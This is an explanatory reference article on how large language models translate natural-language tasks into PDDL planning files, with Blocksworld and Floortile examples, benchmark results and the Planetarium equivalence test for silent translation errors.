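# Translating Natural Language into Formal Planning Languages: Why It Is Hard and How It Fails

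## What a planner needs to be told

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a present situation to a desired one. The program that searches for the sequence is called a planner. Researchers have used planners to order the errands of delivery robots, to reason about driving in city traffic and to coordinate teams of mobile robots. Planners are attractive for these tasks because they can offer guarantees about their results. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes most classical planners as sound and complete, meaning that any plan they return is logically correct and that, if a plan exists, they will return one given enough time.

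The guarantee covers only the description that the planner received. A planner cannot process English instructions or tables. It needs a description of the situation, the available actions and the goal in a formal planning language, which has exact rules of meaning. The standard one since 1998 has been PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language; temporal logic is used for instructions about order and timing. For decades people wrote these descriptions by hand. More recently, researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to translate ordinary language into them. A model used this way, called a formalizer, writes the description and leaves the plan to the planner. If the formalizer gets the description wrong, the planner produces a correct plan for the wrong problem.

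### The parts of a planning task

Classical planning is the simplest form of planning. Every action has one certain outcome, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and the starting point is fully described. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) uses the textbook definition, which begins with a finite set of facts about the world. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. A planning problem has one initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must all be true at the end, so many states may satisfy it. An action has a precondition, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false.

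A single transition rule then fixes how the world changes:

new state = (state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

In symbols, γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), and the action is available only if pre(a) ⊆ s. A plan is a list of actions where each action's preconditions hold in the state produced by the previous action, and every goal fact is true at the end. The rule contains no physics, so whoever defines the actions must write their preconditions and effects to capture facts such as that unsupported blocks fall or that a hand can hold only one thing.

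### Three blocks on a table

PDDL splits a task into two files. The domain file sets the general rules by defining the object types (if any), the predicates and the actions. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of objects, such as `(on B A)` for "B is on A". The problem file gives the objects, initial state and goal of one particular task. Any number of problem files can share one domain file.

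The traditional teaching example is Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot arm rearranges blocks one at a time. The version here follows UMBC's *PDDL and the Blocks World*, a lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. In English, the task might read:

> Block A is on the table, B is on A, and C is on B. The robot's arm is empty. Reverse the stack.

The domain file has five predicates (`on`, `on-table`, `clear`, `arm-empty` and `holding`) and four actions. This is the action for lifting a block off the table:

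```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (not (on-table ?x))
               (not (clear ?x))
               (not (arm-empty))
               (holding ?x)))
```

The question mark marks a variable, for which the planner can substitute any block. `clear` means that nothing is on top. The effects marked `not` are the deleted facts. Of the other actions, `put-down` places a held block on the table, `stack` places it on another block, and `unstack` lifts a block off the one beneath it. The problem file is short:

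```
(define (problem reverse-stack)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (clear C) (on C B) (on B A) (on-table A) (arm-empty))
  (:goal (and (on B C) (on A B))))
```

From these two files a planner can find a plan of six steps.

| Step | Action | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | arm-empty, on-table A, on B A, on C B, clear C |
| 1 | `(unstack C B)` | holding C, on-table A, on B A, clear B |
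| 2 | `(put-down C)` | arm-empty, on-table A, on B A, clear B, on-table C, clear C |
| 3 | `(unstack B A)` | holding B, on-table A, clear A, on-table C, clear C |
| 4 | `(stack B C)` | arm-empty, on-table A, clear A, on-table C, on B C, clear B |
| 5 | `(pick-up A)` | holding A, on-table C, on B C, clear B |
| 6 | `(stack A B)` | arm-empty, on-table C, on B C, on A B, clear A |

Step 5 illustrates the transition rule. Six facts hold after step 4. The action removes three of them (`on-table A`, `clear A`, `arm-empty`) and adds one (`holding A`), which leaves four. A validator, usually the program VAL, repeats this bookkeeping for a finished plan and checks that each precondition held and that the goal is true at the end.

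### Facts that nobody wrote down

A fact missing from the initial state in a problem file counts as false, while a fact missing from the goal may end up either true or false. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) made the rule for initial states the default in *PDDL*, the original manual of the language, and provided a switch, `:open-world`, to turn it off. However, most planners support only a basic subset of PDDL, so a translator cannot count on the switch being available.

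The English version of the task doesn't say that nothing is on top of C, which readers would assume. But if the translator leaves out `(clear C)`, the planner treats C as covered, every `pick-up` and `unstack` fails its precondition, and no action is possible. Experts also make this kind of mistake. One slide in the UMBC lecture leaves `(on-table A)` out of the initial state, even though the fifth step of the plan beside it picks A up from the table. A planner given exactly that input would find no plan, because it could never move A.

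A fact missing from the goal, on the other hand, can be either true or false in the final state. The goal above doesn't specify where C should be. The lecturer explains in a note on the file that it doesn't need to, because with A on B and B on C, C can only be on the table. This is true with three blocks, but with a fourth block D, the goal is satisfied whether D is on the table, on top of A, under C, or still in the robot's grip. If the translator omits `(on A B)`, the planner can stop after step 4 with A still on the table, because that state satisfies the goal as written.

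The difference in consequences follows from the transition rule. In basic PDDL, preconditions and goals can only require facts to be true, so a plan that works from one set of initial facts also works from any larger set. Omitting an initial fact can therefore only rule out plans, while omitting a goal fact can only admit more. The first mistake is often visible because the planner finds no plan, but the second is not. In fuller versions of PDDL, omitting an initial fact can also admit plans, because preconditions can require a fact to be false. If a robot may go through a door only when `(not (locked door1))` holds, and the translator omits the fact that the door is locked, the planner treats it as unlocked and plans a route through it.

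### What the translator has to decide

An English description leaves a number of choices open, and someone must settle them before there is anything for a planner to read.

One decision is which things to treat as objects. In the files above, the blocks are objects, while the table and the arm appear only in the predicates `on-table` and `arm-empty`. An example in the manual by Ghallab and colleagues treats the table as an object. In Gripper, a domain about a robot that carries balls between rooms, each gripper is a named object. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses a version of Blocksworld with three actions, which move a block directly from block to block, from block to table or from table to block. The same reversal takes three steps in that version. All of these descriptions are sensible, but a problem file written for one does not work with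 the domain file of another.

Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that predicates, apart from equality, have no intrinsic meaning. The declaration of a predicate such as `on` fixes its name and number of arguments. The rest of its meaning comes from how the actions change it and which instances the initial state lists. Renaming `on` to `p17` throughout both files therefore doesn't change the plans the planner finds. But swapping the two arguments in only one place, so that `(on A B)` sometimes means that A is beneath B, makes the files inconsistent, even though every name still makes sense to a person.

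Third, descriptions leave facts unsaid, and not only facts like `(clear C)`. The instruction to reverse the stack contains no goal facts, so the translator has to work out what the reversed stack looks like and write down its relations. Zuo and colleagues call a description explicit if it matches the facts in the file phrase by phrase ("b1 is on the table"), and abstract if it summarises a whole state, for instance by saying that all the blocks are in a single tower.

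The hardest information to get from ordinary language is what each action changes. "Pick up the block" suggests one change, that the arm now holds the block. The PDDL action must also list three facts that stop being true. If it omits `(not (arm-empty))`, the arm still counts as empty while holding the block, so it can also pick up every other clear block on the table.

Such omissions do harm because PDDL assumes that whatever an action does not mention stays as it was. This assumption avoids the frame problem, which is the need to account for everything an action leaves unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) dealt with the problem in *STRIPS*, a problem solver designed for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. An earlier system by Cordell Green had treated planning as pure theorem proving, so it needed special axioms to establish, for example, that a box stays where it is when the robot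 moves. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only the relations an operator affects and assumed that the rest persist.

Assuming that an action changes only what its description lists saves a great deal of writing and search, but the list must then be complete. Suppose the planner has worked out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other. When one box moves, the planner must delete its old position and also the conclusion that the boxes are neighbours, which the author of the "push" operator may never have thought of. One remedy is to mark some predicates as primitive and link every derived fact to the primitive facts it rests on.

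### Two senses of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for two unrelated operations. In planning, it means replacing variables with objects, which turns `(pick-up ?x)` into `(pick-up A)`, `(pick-up B)` and `(pick-up C)`. Most planners do this for the entire task before they start searching. The four Blocksworld actions yield 24 concrete actions with three blocks and 20,200 with a hundred, since `stack` and `unstack` each take two blocks. The count grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and on big tasks grounding alone can exhaust time or memory.

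Canonaco and colleagues tried to shorten planning tasks by having GPT-5 delete objects, actions and predicates that looked irrelevant to the goal. In one domain, the average number of concrete actions fell from about 385,000 to 17,000. But across all seven domains, 36 of the 175 shortened tasks no longer led to a plan that was valid for the original task.

The other sense of grounding comes from cognitive science. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols of a formal system could have a meaning intrinsic to the system, rather than one that depends on the meanings in our heads. Planning raises a more modest, practical version of this problem, because something must connect the symbol `B` with a particular wooden block, and `(clear B)` with the condition of that block's upper surface. PDDL cannot make this connection. In this reference, grounding always means the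 connection between symbols and things, which becomes a separate problem when the input is a camera image or a stream of observations.

### Half a century of writing by hand

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a program whose input researchers wrote themselves, operator by operator. Both that practice and the format of preconditions, additions and deletions remained in use after the program itself, and "STRIPS" is now the name of the basic subset of PDDL.

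PDDL was created for a planning competition in 1998, when a committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale needed a common notation so that different planners could attempt the same problems. *PDDL papers*, a reading list kept by ICAPS, the field's main conference, gives the committee's manual as the original definition. The committee wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do, and deliberately left out advice on how to search. The organisers of the next competition, in 2000, dropped many features that the first had not used. Later editions added other features, including numbers and durations, but people still had to write the descriptions themselves.

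Writing domain and problem files is slow and requires someone who knows both the subject and the notation. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (November 2026) still describes building domain files as manual, time-consuming and dependent on expertise. An expert writes the domain file once and revises it when requirements change, but every new task needs a new problem file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) assumes an expert will supply the domain file and identifies the remaining bottleneck as getting goals from users, who do not know PDDL.

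So a planner is general in principle, but in practice it works only in domains that somebody has already modelled. Research also relies on a small set of domains. The seven in Liu and colleagues' experiments all come from past planning competitions, and they include versions of the three that Zuo and colleagues chose. Researchers hope that language-model formalizers will extend planning beyond these few domains. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) describes several attempts, including extracting a cyber-attacker's actions from published vulnerability reports and amending the preconditions of a household robot's actions after a plan has failed.

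### Parseable, solvable, correct

Zuo and colleagues judge a translation by three tests, each stricter than the last. A problem file is parseable if a program can read it as valid PDDL. It is solvable if some plan also leads from its initial state to its goal. It is correct if it also describes the intended task. To test correctness, they compare the file with a reference file that uses the same domain. They first add to each goal every fact that must be true whenever that goal is reached, then look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the initial states and the goals identical. They add these facts because a goal with `(on-table C)` and one without it can describe the same task, as in the example above.

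The errors fall into two kinds. A syntax error breaks the language's grammar or contradicts a declaration, and a parser reports it. People who know PDDL well make these errors regularly. The first worked example in the 1998 manual by Ghallab and colleagues declares the predicate `in` with two arguments and then uses it with one. A semantic error is a well-formed statement that describes the intended task falsely or incompletely. The manual came with a syntax checker and a solution checker, but neither can detect a semantic error as such, because the files don't record what the writer intended.

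The three-block task shows how a semantic error can go undetected. Five predicates and three blocks give 19 possible facts and hence 524,288 sets of facts. Only 22 of those sets describe situations that the robot can bring about, but PDDL accepts any of the others as an initial state. Suppose a translator adds `(clear B)`, overlooking that C is on B. The arm can now pull B out from under C, place it on top of C, and then put A on B. The shortest plan drops from six steps to four and ends with B on C and C on B at the same time. VAL approves the plan because every precondition held and all the goal facts are true.

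| Change to the problem file | Parseable | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ontable` written for `on-table` | no | no | no |
| `(clear C)` missing from the initial state | yes | no | no |
| `(on A B)` missing from the goal | yes | yes | no |
| `(clear B)` added to the initial state | yes | yes | no |
| `(on-table C)` added to the goal | yes | yes | yes |

The missing `(on A B)` and the added `(clear B)` are silent failures. The translation is wrong, but the planner still returns a plan and no program reports an error. Such failures are common enough that Zuo and colleagues found far more solvable files than correct ones. They needed a correct reference file to detect the failures, and a person who asks a robot to reverse a stack of blocks doesn't have one.

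## LLM+P: translating the task when an expert supplies the rules

LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues built in 2023, gives the language model only the problem file to write. A human expert has already written the domain file, which is the harder of the two to generate from text. If the expert made no mistakes, any error in the translation must lie in the objects, the initial state or the goal. The system handles a request in five steps:

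1. The expert supplies the domain file.
2. The prompt includes one worked example, a small task in English together with its correct problem file.
3. GPT-4 reads the example and the new task in English, and writes a problem file for the new task.
4. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, reads both files and searches for a plan.
5. GPT-4 puts the plan into English, or a robot carries it out.

### What the worked example supplies

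Liu and colleagues show the effect of the example on a Blocksworld task. Five blocks start in one tower, in the order b1, b2, b4, b3, b5 from bottom to top. The goal is to put b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. The English description includes every fact needed for the initial state. Without an example, GPT-4 wrote a file that looked like PDDL but had three faults.

| In the English task | GPT-4's file without an example | What the planner needed |
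|---|---|---|
| the arm is empty | `(empty)` | `(arm-empty)` |
| b1 is on the table | no such fact | `(on-table b1)` |
| there are five blocks | five objects of type `block` | five objects with no special type |

GPT-4 invented the predicate `empty` and the type `block`. Both are syntax errors because the domain file declares neither. GPT-4 had little chance of avoiding them, because the prompt contained the English task and an instruction but not the domain file, and the expert's name for the predicate, `arm-empty`, can't be inferred from the English. The missing table fact is a semantic error that GPT-4 could have avoided, since the fact is explicit in the text. Correcting only the names would have produced a parseable file with no solution, as with the lecture slide that left out `(on-table A)`.

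Once the prompt included an example, GPT-4 wrote a problem file that Fast Downward solved with a 12-step plan. The example describes a different tower of five blocks, and its problem file contains both `(arm-empty)` and `(on-table b4)`, so GPT-4 had a pattern to copy for each. Later prompts often include the domain file too. For example, the prompt in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) includes that file and a warning not to omit facts about support, location, holding and emptiness.

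### Success rates, and what they count

Liu and colleagues tested the September 2023 version of GPT-4 on seven domains with 20 tasks each. The success rate was 0% in every domain without the worked example, and ranged from 0% to 100% with it. In *TIC*, Agarwal and Sreepathy (2024) later ran the same method on the same tasks, but they compared each problem file with a reference file, whereas Liu and colleagues judged it by the planner's output. The table gives success rates as percentages of tasks, with GPT-4 as the model in both studies. A dash means Liu and colleagues gave no separate figure.

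| Domain | What the robots must do | Liu: optimal plan | Liu: any plan | Agarwal and Sreepathy: file matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | mix cocktails | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | rearrange blocks | 90 | – | 88 |
| Floortile | paint a pattern on a floor | 0 | – | 0 |
| Grippers | carry objects between rooms | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Storage | lift crates into a depot | 85 | – | 40 |
| Termes | build towers and climb on them | 20 | – | 53 |
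| Tyreworld | replace flat tyres | 10 | 90 | 72 |

Fast Downward ran with two settings, each with a limit of 200 seconds. One guarantees an optimal plan but often ran out of time, because it has to prove that no better plan exists. The other is quicker but gives no guarantee. In Barman, the optimal setting succeeded on 4 of the 20 tasks and the quicker one on all of them. Both settings read the same files, so the gap reflects the difficulty of the search, not a fault in the translation.

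Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a real home robot, which had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4 wrote the distances between places into the problem file, and the planner found the optimal route, in which the robot dealt with the can on the way to the pantry, for a plan cost of 22. In the plan that GPT-4 wrote by itself, the robot went to the pantry first and came back for the can, for a cost of 31.

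The two studies' results differ on Storage, where the planner found plans for 85% of the tasks but only 40% of the files matched. Some of the gap may not reflect translation errors, since Agarwal and Sreepathy reject any file with a different number of goal facts, even if the extra facts change nothing. Some may also come from changes to GPT-4 between the studies. In Termes, the share of files that matched was higher than the share of tasks with plans, which suggests that the two runs are not strictly comparable.

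Agarwal and Sreepathy then asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the task descriptions and left the worked examples unchanged. With GPT-4 as the translator, the success rate was 100% in Barman and Blocksworld. It fell from 95% to 0% in Grippers, and also to 0% in Storage, Termes and Tyreworld, where it had started lower. The paraphrases are close to the originals. In Grippers, for instance, a list of short sentences about where each ball is became one long sentence. Much of the original success therefore probably depended on new tasks being worded like the example.

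### Why Floortile failed completely

In Floortile, robots move around a grid and paint the tiles next to them, but cannot step on a painted tile. The English text of one task names 15 tiles in five rows of three and gives the positions of two robots and the colour each tile should have. It omits which tiles are next to each other. A reader can infer this from the layout and names such as `tile-2-2` and `tile-2-3`, but the planner treats these names as arbitrary labels, so the problem file has to contain an `up`, `down`, `left` or `right` fact for every step from one tile to its neighbour.

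GPT-4's files left the tiles disconnected, so the robots could not move or paint anything and the planner found no plan. This failure was visible, but an extra fact declaring two distant tiles adjacent would have let a robot jump across the floor, and the planner would have used it without reporting an error.

The number of these facts is easy to work out. A grid with m rows and n columns has m(n − 1) pairs of tiles side by side and n(m − 1) pairs one above the other, and each pair needs two facts, one for each direction:

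adjacency facts = 2[m(n − 1) + n(m − 1)]

A 3-by-3 grid needs 24 facts, the 5-by-3 grid above needs 44, and a 10-by-10 grid needs 360. If a model gets each fact right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99 raised to the number of facts. That is about 79% for the 3-by-3 grid, 64% for the 5-by-3 grid and 3% for the 10-by-10 grid. To have a 79% chance on the 10-by-10 grid, the model would need to get each fact right with probability of about 0.9993.

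The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful here, because a model writes the facts one after another and tends to continue whatever pattern it has started. Success therefore depends more on whether the pattern is right than on the size of the grid. For example, the benchmark's English text prints row 0 at the top, but in the reference files `up` leads to the higher row number, which is further down the page. A model that followed the printed layout would get every vertical fact backwards.

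The Floortile scores look more like the result of a wrong pattern than of accumulated slips. Independent slips could produce 0 out of 20 only if the model were much less reliable. If it got each fact right 90% of the time, for example, it would get a 5-by-3 grid right about 1% of the time. But Agarwal and Sreepathy found that GPT-3.5, the weaker model, got 27% of the Floortile files right, while GPT-4 got none. There is no obvious reason for the stronger model to make more random slips.

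Newer models do better on Floortile but still fail many of its tasks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 26% of the tasks alone and 68.7% as part of a system of cooperating agents.

### Does accuracy fall as tasks grow?

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, a benchmark that allows a direct test. It covers 13 domains, including Logistics, Elevators and Rovers, and sorts tasks into four levels by number of objects, from 1–10 to 31–40. The median plan has 15 steps at the lowest level and 86.5 at the highest. A program wrote the English by turning each object, initial fact and goal in a PDDL file into a set phrase, so the text leaves far less for the model to infer than Floortile does. About 460,000 pairs of text and file remained after a planner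 confirmed it could solve the files.

The researchers tested four small open models on 1,000 tasks, first as they were, and then after training on the benchmark's own examples and with up to five rounds of planner feedback. The table gives percentages. "Solvable" is the share of parseable files for which the planner found a plan.

| Model | Parseable before | Solvable before | Parseable after | Solvable after |
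|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3 | 9.7 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.1 | 24.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 84.6 | 32.4 | 90.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9 | 37.5 | 79.0 | 37.6 |

The untrained models mostly wrote files that a parser accepts, but most of those files had no solution. A typical unsolvable file in Logistics has the same kind of error as in Floortile: it declares the package, the truck and the locations correctly but leaves out a road between two of the locations, so the truck cannot move.

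As tasks grew from 10 to 40 objects, the share of the untrained baseline's files that were solvable fell from about 13% to about 9%, and the overlap between its facts and the reference facts fell from about 50% to about 26%. With planner feedback, about 42% of the files were still solvable at 40 objects.

These figures don't fit the simple calculation. If four times as many objects meant four times as many facts, each with the same independent chance of being right, a rate of 13% would drop to 0.13⁴, or about 0.03%. The actual rate was 9%. The overlap, which is measured fact by fact, should have stayed the same, but it halved. The models may have learned some patterns and not others, so that they succeed on certain tasks at almost any size, but on the rest their output gets worse as it gets longer. The averages also mix very different domains. In Logistics, training and feedback raised the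 solvable share from about 13% to about 78%, but in Openstacks, a domain about limited resources, better syntax brought no similar gain.

All four models are small by current standards. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. The English descriptions again listed the facts one by one, and a file counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at every size. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but dropped to 30% at 100.

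Among its faulty files, 64% had extra initial facts and 57% were missing goal facts, the two kinds of error that usually lead to silent failures. Only 14% were missing initial facts.

The researchers then had the same model translate one sentence at a time and joined the lines afterwards. Its score at 100 blocks rose from 30% to 100%. So the model could translate each sentence correctly, and the length of the job caused the errors. This contradicts the independence assumption, under which the chance of an error on each line is the same in a long file as in a short one.

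*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) also found that a formalizer can handle large tasks, even when it writes the domain file too. The benchmark has tasks with up to 310 objects. The system, which uses DeepSeek v4 Flash and can call a parser and a planner while it works, solved the largest task in the test set.

### Letting a program write the facts

Adjacency facts follow from a rule, so nobody needs to write them one at a time. A few lines of Python produce them for a Floortile grid of any size:

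```
for r in range(rows):
    for c in range(1, cols + 1):
        if c < cols:
            add("right", tile(r, c+1), tile(r, c))
            add("left",  tile(r, c),   tile(r, c+1))
        if r + 1 < rows:
            add("up",    tile(r+1, c), tile(r, c))
            add("down",  tile(r, c),   tile(r+1, c))
```

Agarwal and Sreepathy applied this idea to the LLM+P tasks in 2024, using logic rules instead of Python. The language model writes a short logic program containing only the facts given in the English description, such as each tile's row and column and each robot's position. Hand-written domain rules then derive the rest, including which tiles are adjacent and which are clear because no robot stands on them. Ordinary code prints the result as PDDL. With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both reached 100% on all seven domains, including Floortile.

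An expert now has to write these rules as well as the domain file, and the rules sometimes include facts missing from the English description. The Floortile rules specify that robot 1 starts with white paint and robot 2 with black, but the English description specifies only that each robot can paint in white or black. A translator could not have worked out the starting colours from that text, so some of the method's advantage on Floortile may come from information the expert added.

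Owen Jiang and colleagues wrote tasks in which a short description stands for a great many facts, like 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in a single stack. The model reads the description and the domain file, then writes a Python program that prints the problem file. The program stays about the same length however large the task is. The researchers then prompt the model again to check its repeating patterns. In tests on four domains with up to 100 blocks, floors, locations or children, the best models made no errors with this method at any size, and weaker ones improved.

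Strong models can also write the facts out directly for fairly large tasks. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 80% and 90% of the files right with 300 children, but neither could finish with 1,000. So for the best models, the program mainly shortens the output on medium-sized tasks and makes very large ones possible.

The remaining errors are in the rule itself. The researchers examined a small sample of faulty programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote without the second prompt. In Childsnack, every error was in the loop that assigns children to tables. One task put children 2 to 11 at the first table, 12 to 21 at the second, and the rest at the third together with child 1. The model's program divided the children into equal groups in order, so child 1 and several others went to the wrong table. A mistake like this affects many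 facts at once, but a person can find it by reading one line of code, which is easier than checking hundreds of facts.

A program also depends on the numbers the model gives it. If the model gives it the wrong number of rows, the program would print a regular grid of the wrong size. *SokoBench* (2026) tested models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a walled grid, and had them write the problem files directly. Some files had correct syntax but described a different puzzle, and the evidence suggested that the models had trouble measuring the map.

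Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, add checks on the program's output. They aim to produce many practice tasks for a domain rather than translate one person's request, but the same checks could serve both purposes. A user writes tests for what is legal in the domain, for example that no block sits on itself and that every truck is in exactly one place. The user also states any further conditions in formal logic, such as a goal with all the blocks in one tower. The model writes a generator, and the system runs it at many sizes and returns any failures to the model to fix. The system then discards any file that breaks a condition. This rules out impossible states at any size, but it cannot confirm that a file describes a particular request unless someone has already put that request into logic, which is what the formalizer was meant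 to do.

### Translating only the goal

Some applications can avoid the long lists. If a computer game or a robot's software already stores the initial state, the language model has to translate only the goal. A goal is usually short, and the user's sentence contains most of the information required to write it.

*Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this narrower task with two versions of GPT-3.5. When the English described each stack block by block, 99% of the goals were right. Accuracy fell to 52% when the text listed a stack's blocks in order, because the model got the order wrong whenever the list ran from top to bottom. Accuracy was 57% for requests such as a stack of two blocks, where the model had to choose and count the blocks, and 15% when several blocks had the same colour. In a set of household tasks,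 the model correctly translated requests to put an object into the box with two books 96% of the time, but only 74% for the box with three books.

The worked example in the prompt affected accuracy here too. The model got 32% of the 12-block goals right when the example had 4 blocks, and 99% when it had 12. It sometimes copied the example, and wrote a goal with two stacks when the request was for four.

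The model also treated every request as possible. When told to put two oranges on the table in a kitchen that had none, it made up two orange objects. It translated a request to put a sliced plate on the table by adding the goal that the plate be sliced, although it answered correctly when asked directly whether a plate can be sliced.

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals collected from employees of a company that uses planning to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL. Half of the 90 could not be expressed in the given domain, and for these the right answer was to say so. All six models scored above 92%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 96%, and GPT-4.1 was the fastest and least accurate.

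The researchers reached these figures only after changing the prompt. At first it contained the whole problem file, but accuracy dropped on tasks with many initial facts, so they replaced the file with a list of the objects. Models evidently have difficulty reading long lists as well as writing them. With early versions of the prompt, the model also produced many goals for requests that the domain could not express. It produced fewer after the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

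The scores imply 33 wrong answers out of 540. In 18, the model wrote a goal for a request that could not be expressed as one, and in 9 it refused a request it could have translated. One answer had invalid syntax, which leaves about five wrong goals for requests that could be translated. A refusal does little harm, because the tester sees it and can rephrase the request.

It is worse if the model writes a goal for a request that the domain can't express. One such request was to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes of play. The domain has a count of resources but no way to state the time limit. If a model drops the limit and includes only the resources in the goal, the planner will find a plan, and the tester may believe that the game passed the test even though nobody checked the time limit.

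## Files that can be solved but describe the wrong task

LLM+P counted a translation as a success if the planner found a plan. But the planner never receives the user's request, so finding a plan shows only that the file describes some achievable task. Planetarium, a benchmark that Zuo and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025, tests whether the file describes the task the user asked for.

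In one of its Blocksworld tasks, three blocks stand in two towers, b1 alone and b2 on b3. The request is to turn each tower upside down. Suppose a model gets the initial state right but writes a goal that puts all three blocks in one tower.

```
; what the user asked for
(:goal (and (on b3 b2) (on-table b2) (on-table b1)))

; solvable, but a different task
(:goal (and (on b3 b2) (on b2 b1) (on-table b1)))
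```

Each goal has a four-step plan. The arm lifts b2 off b3, sets it down, picks up b3 and places it on b2. The plans differ only in whether the arm sets b2 on the table or on b1. Both plans pass VAL's checks and have the same length, so neither validation nor plan length distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. A goal that repeated the initial state would also pass, with a plan of zero steps.

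A task can have many correct files, so comparing the text of a file with a reference file doesn't solve the problem. If the goal is one block on top of another, a translator may call the blocks a and b or o1 and o2, and may include or leave out the facts that the lower block is on the table, the upper one is clear and the arm is empty. A textual comparison would reject most of these versions.

### The equivalence test

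Zuo and colleagues assume that both files use the same domain file, and so the same predicates and actions. Two files then describe the same task if some one-to-one renaming of objects, φ, turns the initial state of one into that of the other, and does the same for their goal states:

φ(init₁) = init₂ and φ(G₁) = G₂

Here G is the set of all states that satisfy the goal and that the agent can reach from the initial state. This set can be enormous, so the test works with a completed goal, g*, which contains every fact that is true in all of those states:

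g* = ⋂ G

Adding these facts to a goal excludes none of the reachable states that satisfy it, because the facts are already true in all of them. So if two solvable files have the same initial state, their goals allow the same reachable states exactly when their completed goals, with these facts added, are the same. The test can therefore compare two short lists of facts instead of listing the states.

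It runs in four steps:

1. It turns each file into graphs, one for the initial state and one for the goal. Every object becomes a node, and so does every fact. The fact `(on a b)` becomes a node labelled `on`, with one edge to a, marked as the first argument, and one to b, marked as the second.
2. It looks for an early answer. If the files have different numbers of objects, or their initial graphs don't match, they are not equivalent. If everything matches already, they are.
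3. In the remaining cases, it completes both goals.
4. It joins each file's initial graph to its completed goal graph, then searches for a one-to-one matching of nodes that preserves every label and edge.

Joining the graphs means that the same renaming must work for both the initial state and the goal. Zuo and colleagues prove that the test accepts a pair of files exactly when the pair meets the definition. The test takes an average of 12 milliseconds per pair on a laptop.

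### Two blocks, then three

A small example shows what completing a goal does. With two blocks, a and b, Blocksworld has five possible states: both blocks on the table, a on b, b on a, a in the arm, and b in the arm. Only one of them contains `(on a b)`, and in that state b is on the table, a is clear and the arm is empty. The completed goal is therefore:

`(on a b) (on-table b) (clear a) (arm-empty)`

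A translator who writes only `(on a b)` and one who writes all four facts have described the same task.

With a third block, c, four of the 22 possible states contain `(on a b)`.

| Where c is | Is b on the table? | Is a clear? | Is the arm empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the table, by itself | yes | yes | yes |
| on top of a | yes | no | yes |
| in the arm | yes | yes | no |
| underneath b | no | yes | yes |

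No other fact holds in all four, so the completed goal is just `(on a b)`. Adding `(on-table b)` now changes the task, because it rules out the last row. If b starts on c and a starts on the table, the arm can satisfy `(on a b)` in two steps by picking up a and placing it on b. If b must also be on the table, the arm has to move b there first, and the plan takes four steps.

Zuo and colleagues wrote rules for each domain that find the implied facts directly, so the program doesn't list states as this table does. In the two-block case, the goal doesn't specify what is above a or beneath b. Either gap could be filled only by putting b on a, which would make a loop, so a must be clear and b must be on the table. The arm must be empty because no block remains for it to hold. With a third block, the rules add nothing, because that block could be above a, beneath b or in the arm. In Gripper, one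 rule is that if the goal assigns every ball to a room, all the grippers must be free. Another is that if there is only one room, the robot must be in it.

### When any block will do

Some requests, such as one for a tower of three blocks, leave the choice of objects open. A goal in basic PDDL is a list of facts that must all be true, with no way to write "or", so the file has to name particular blocks in a particular order, and any choice should count as correct. For these tasks, the test doesn't join the initial state and the goal. It compares the two files' initial states and goals separately, and each comparison can rename the objects differently.

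The benchmark applies this looser comparison only to suitable types of task. It would be useless for a request to reverse a stack of three. The stack and its reverse are identical when names are ignored, so a file that specified no change would pass.

Even where it is appropriate, the looser comparison can accept a file that leads to unnecessary steps. If three blocks already form a tower and the user asks for a tower of three, the arm doesn't need to do anything. But if the model writes a goal with the blocks in the opposite order, the arm must take six steps to reverse the stack, and the test still counts the file as correct.

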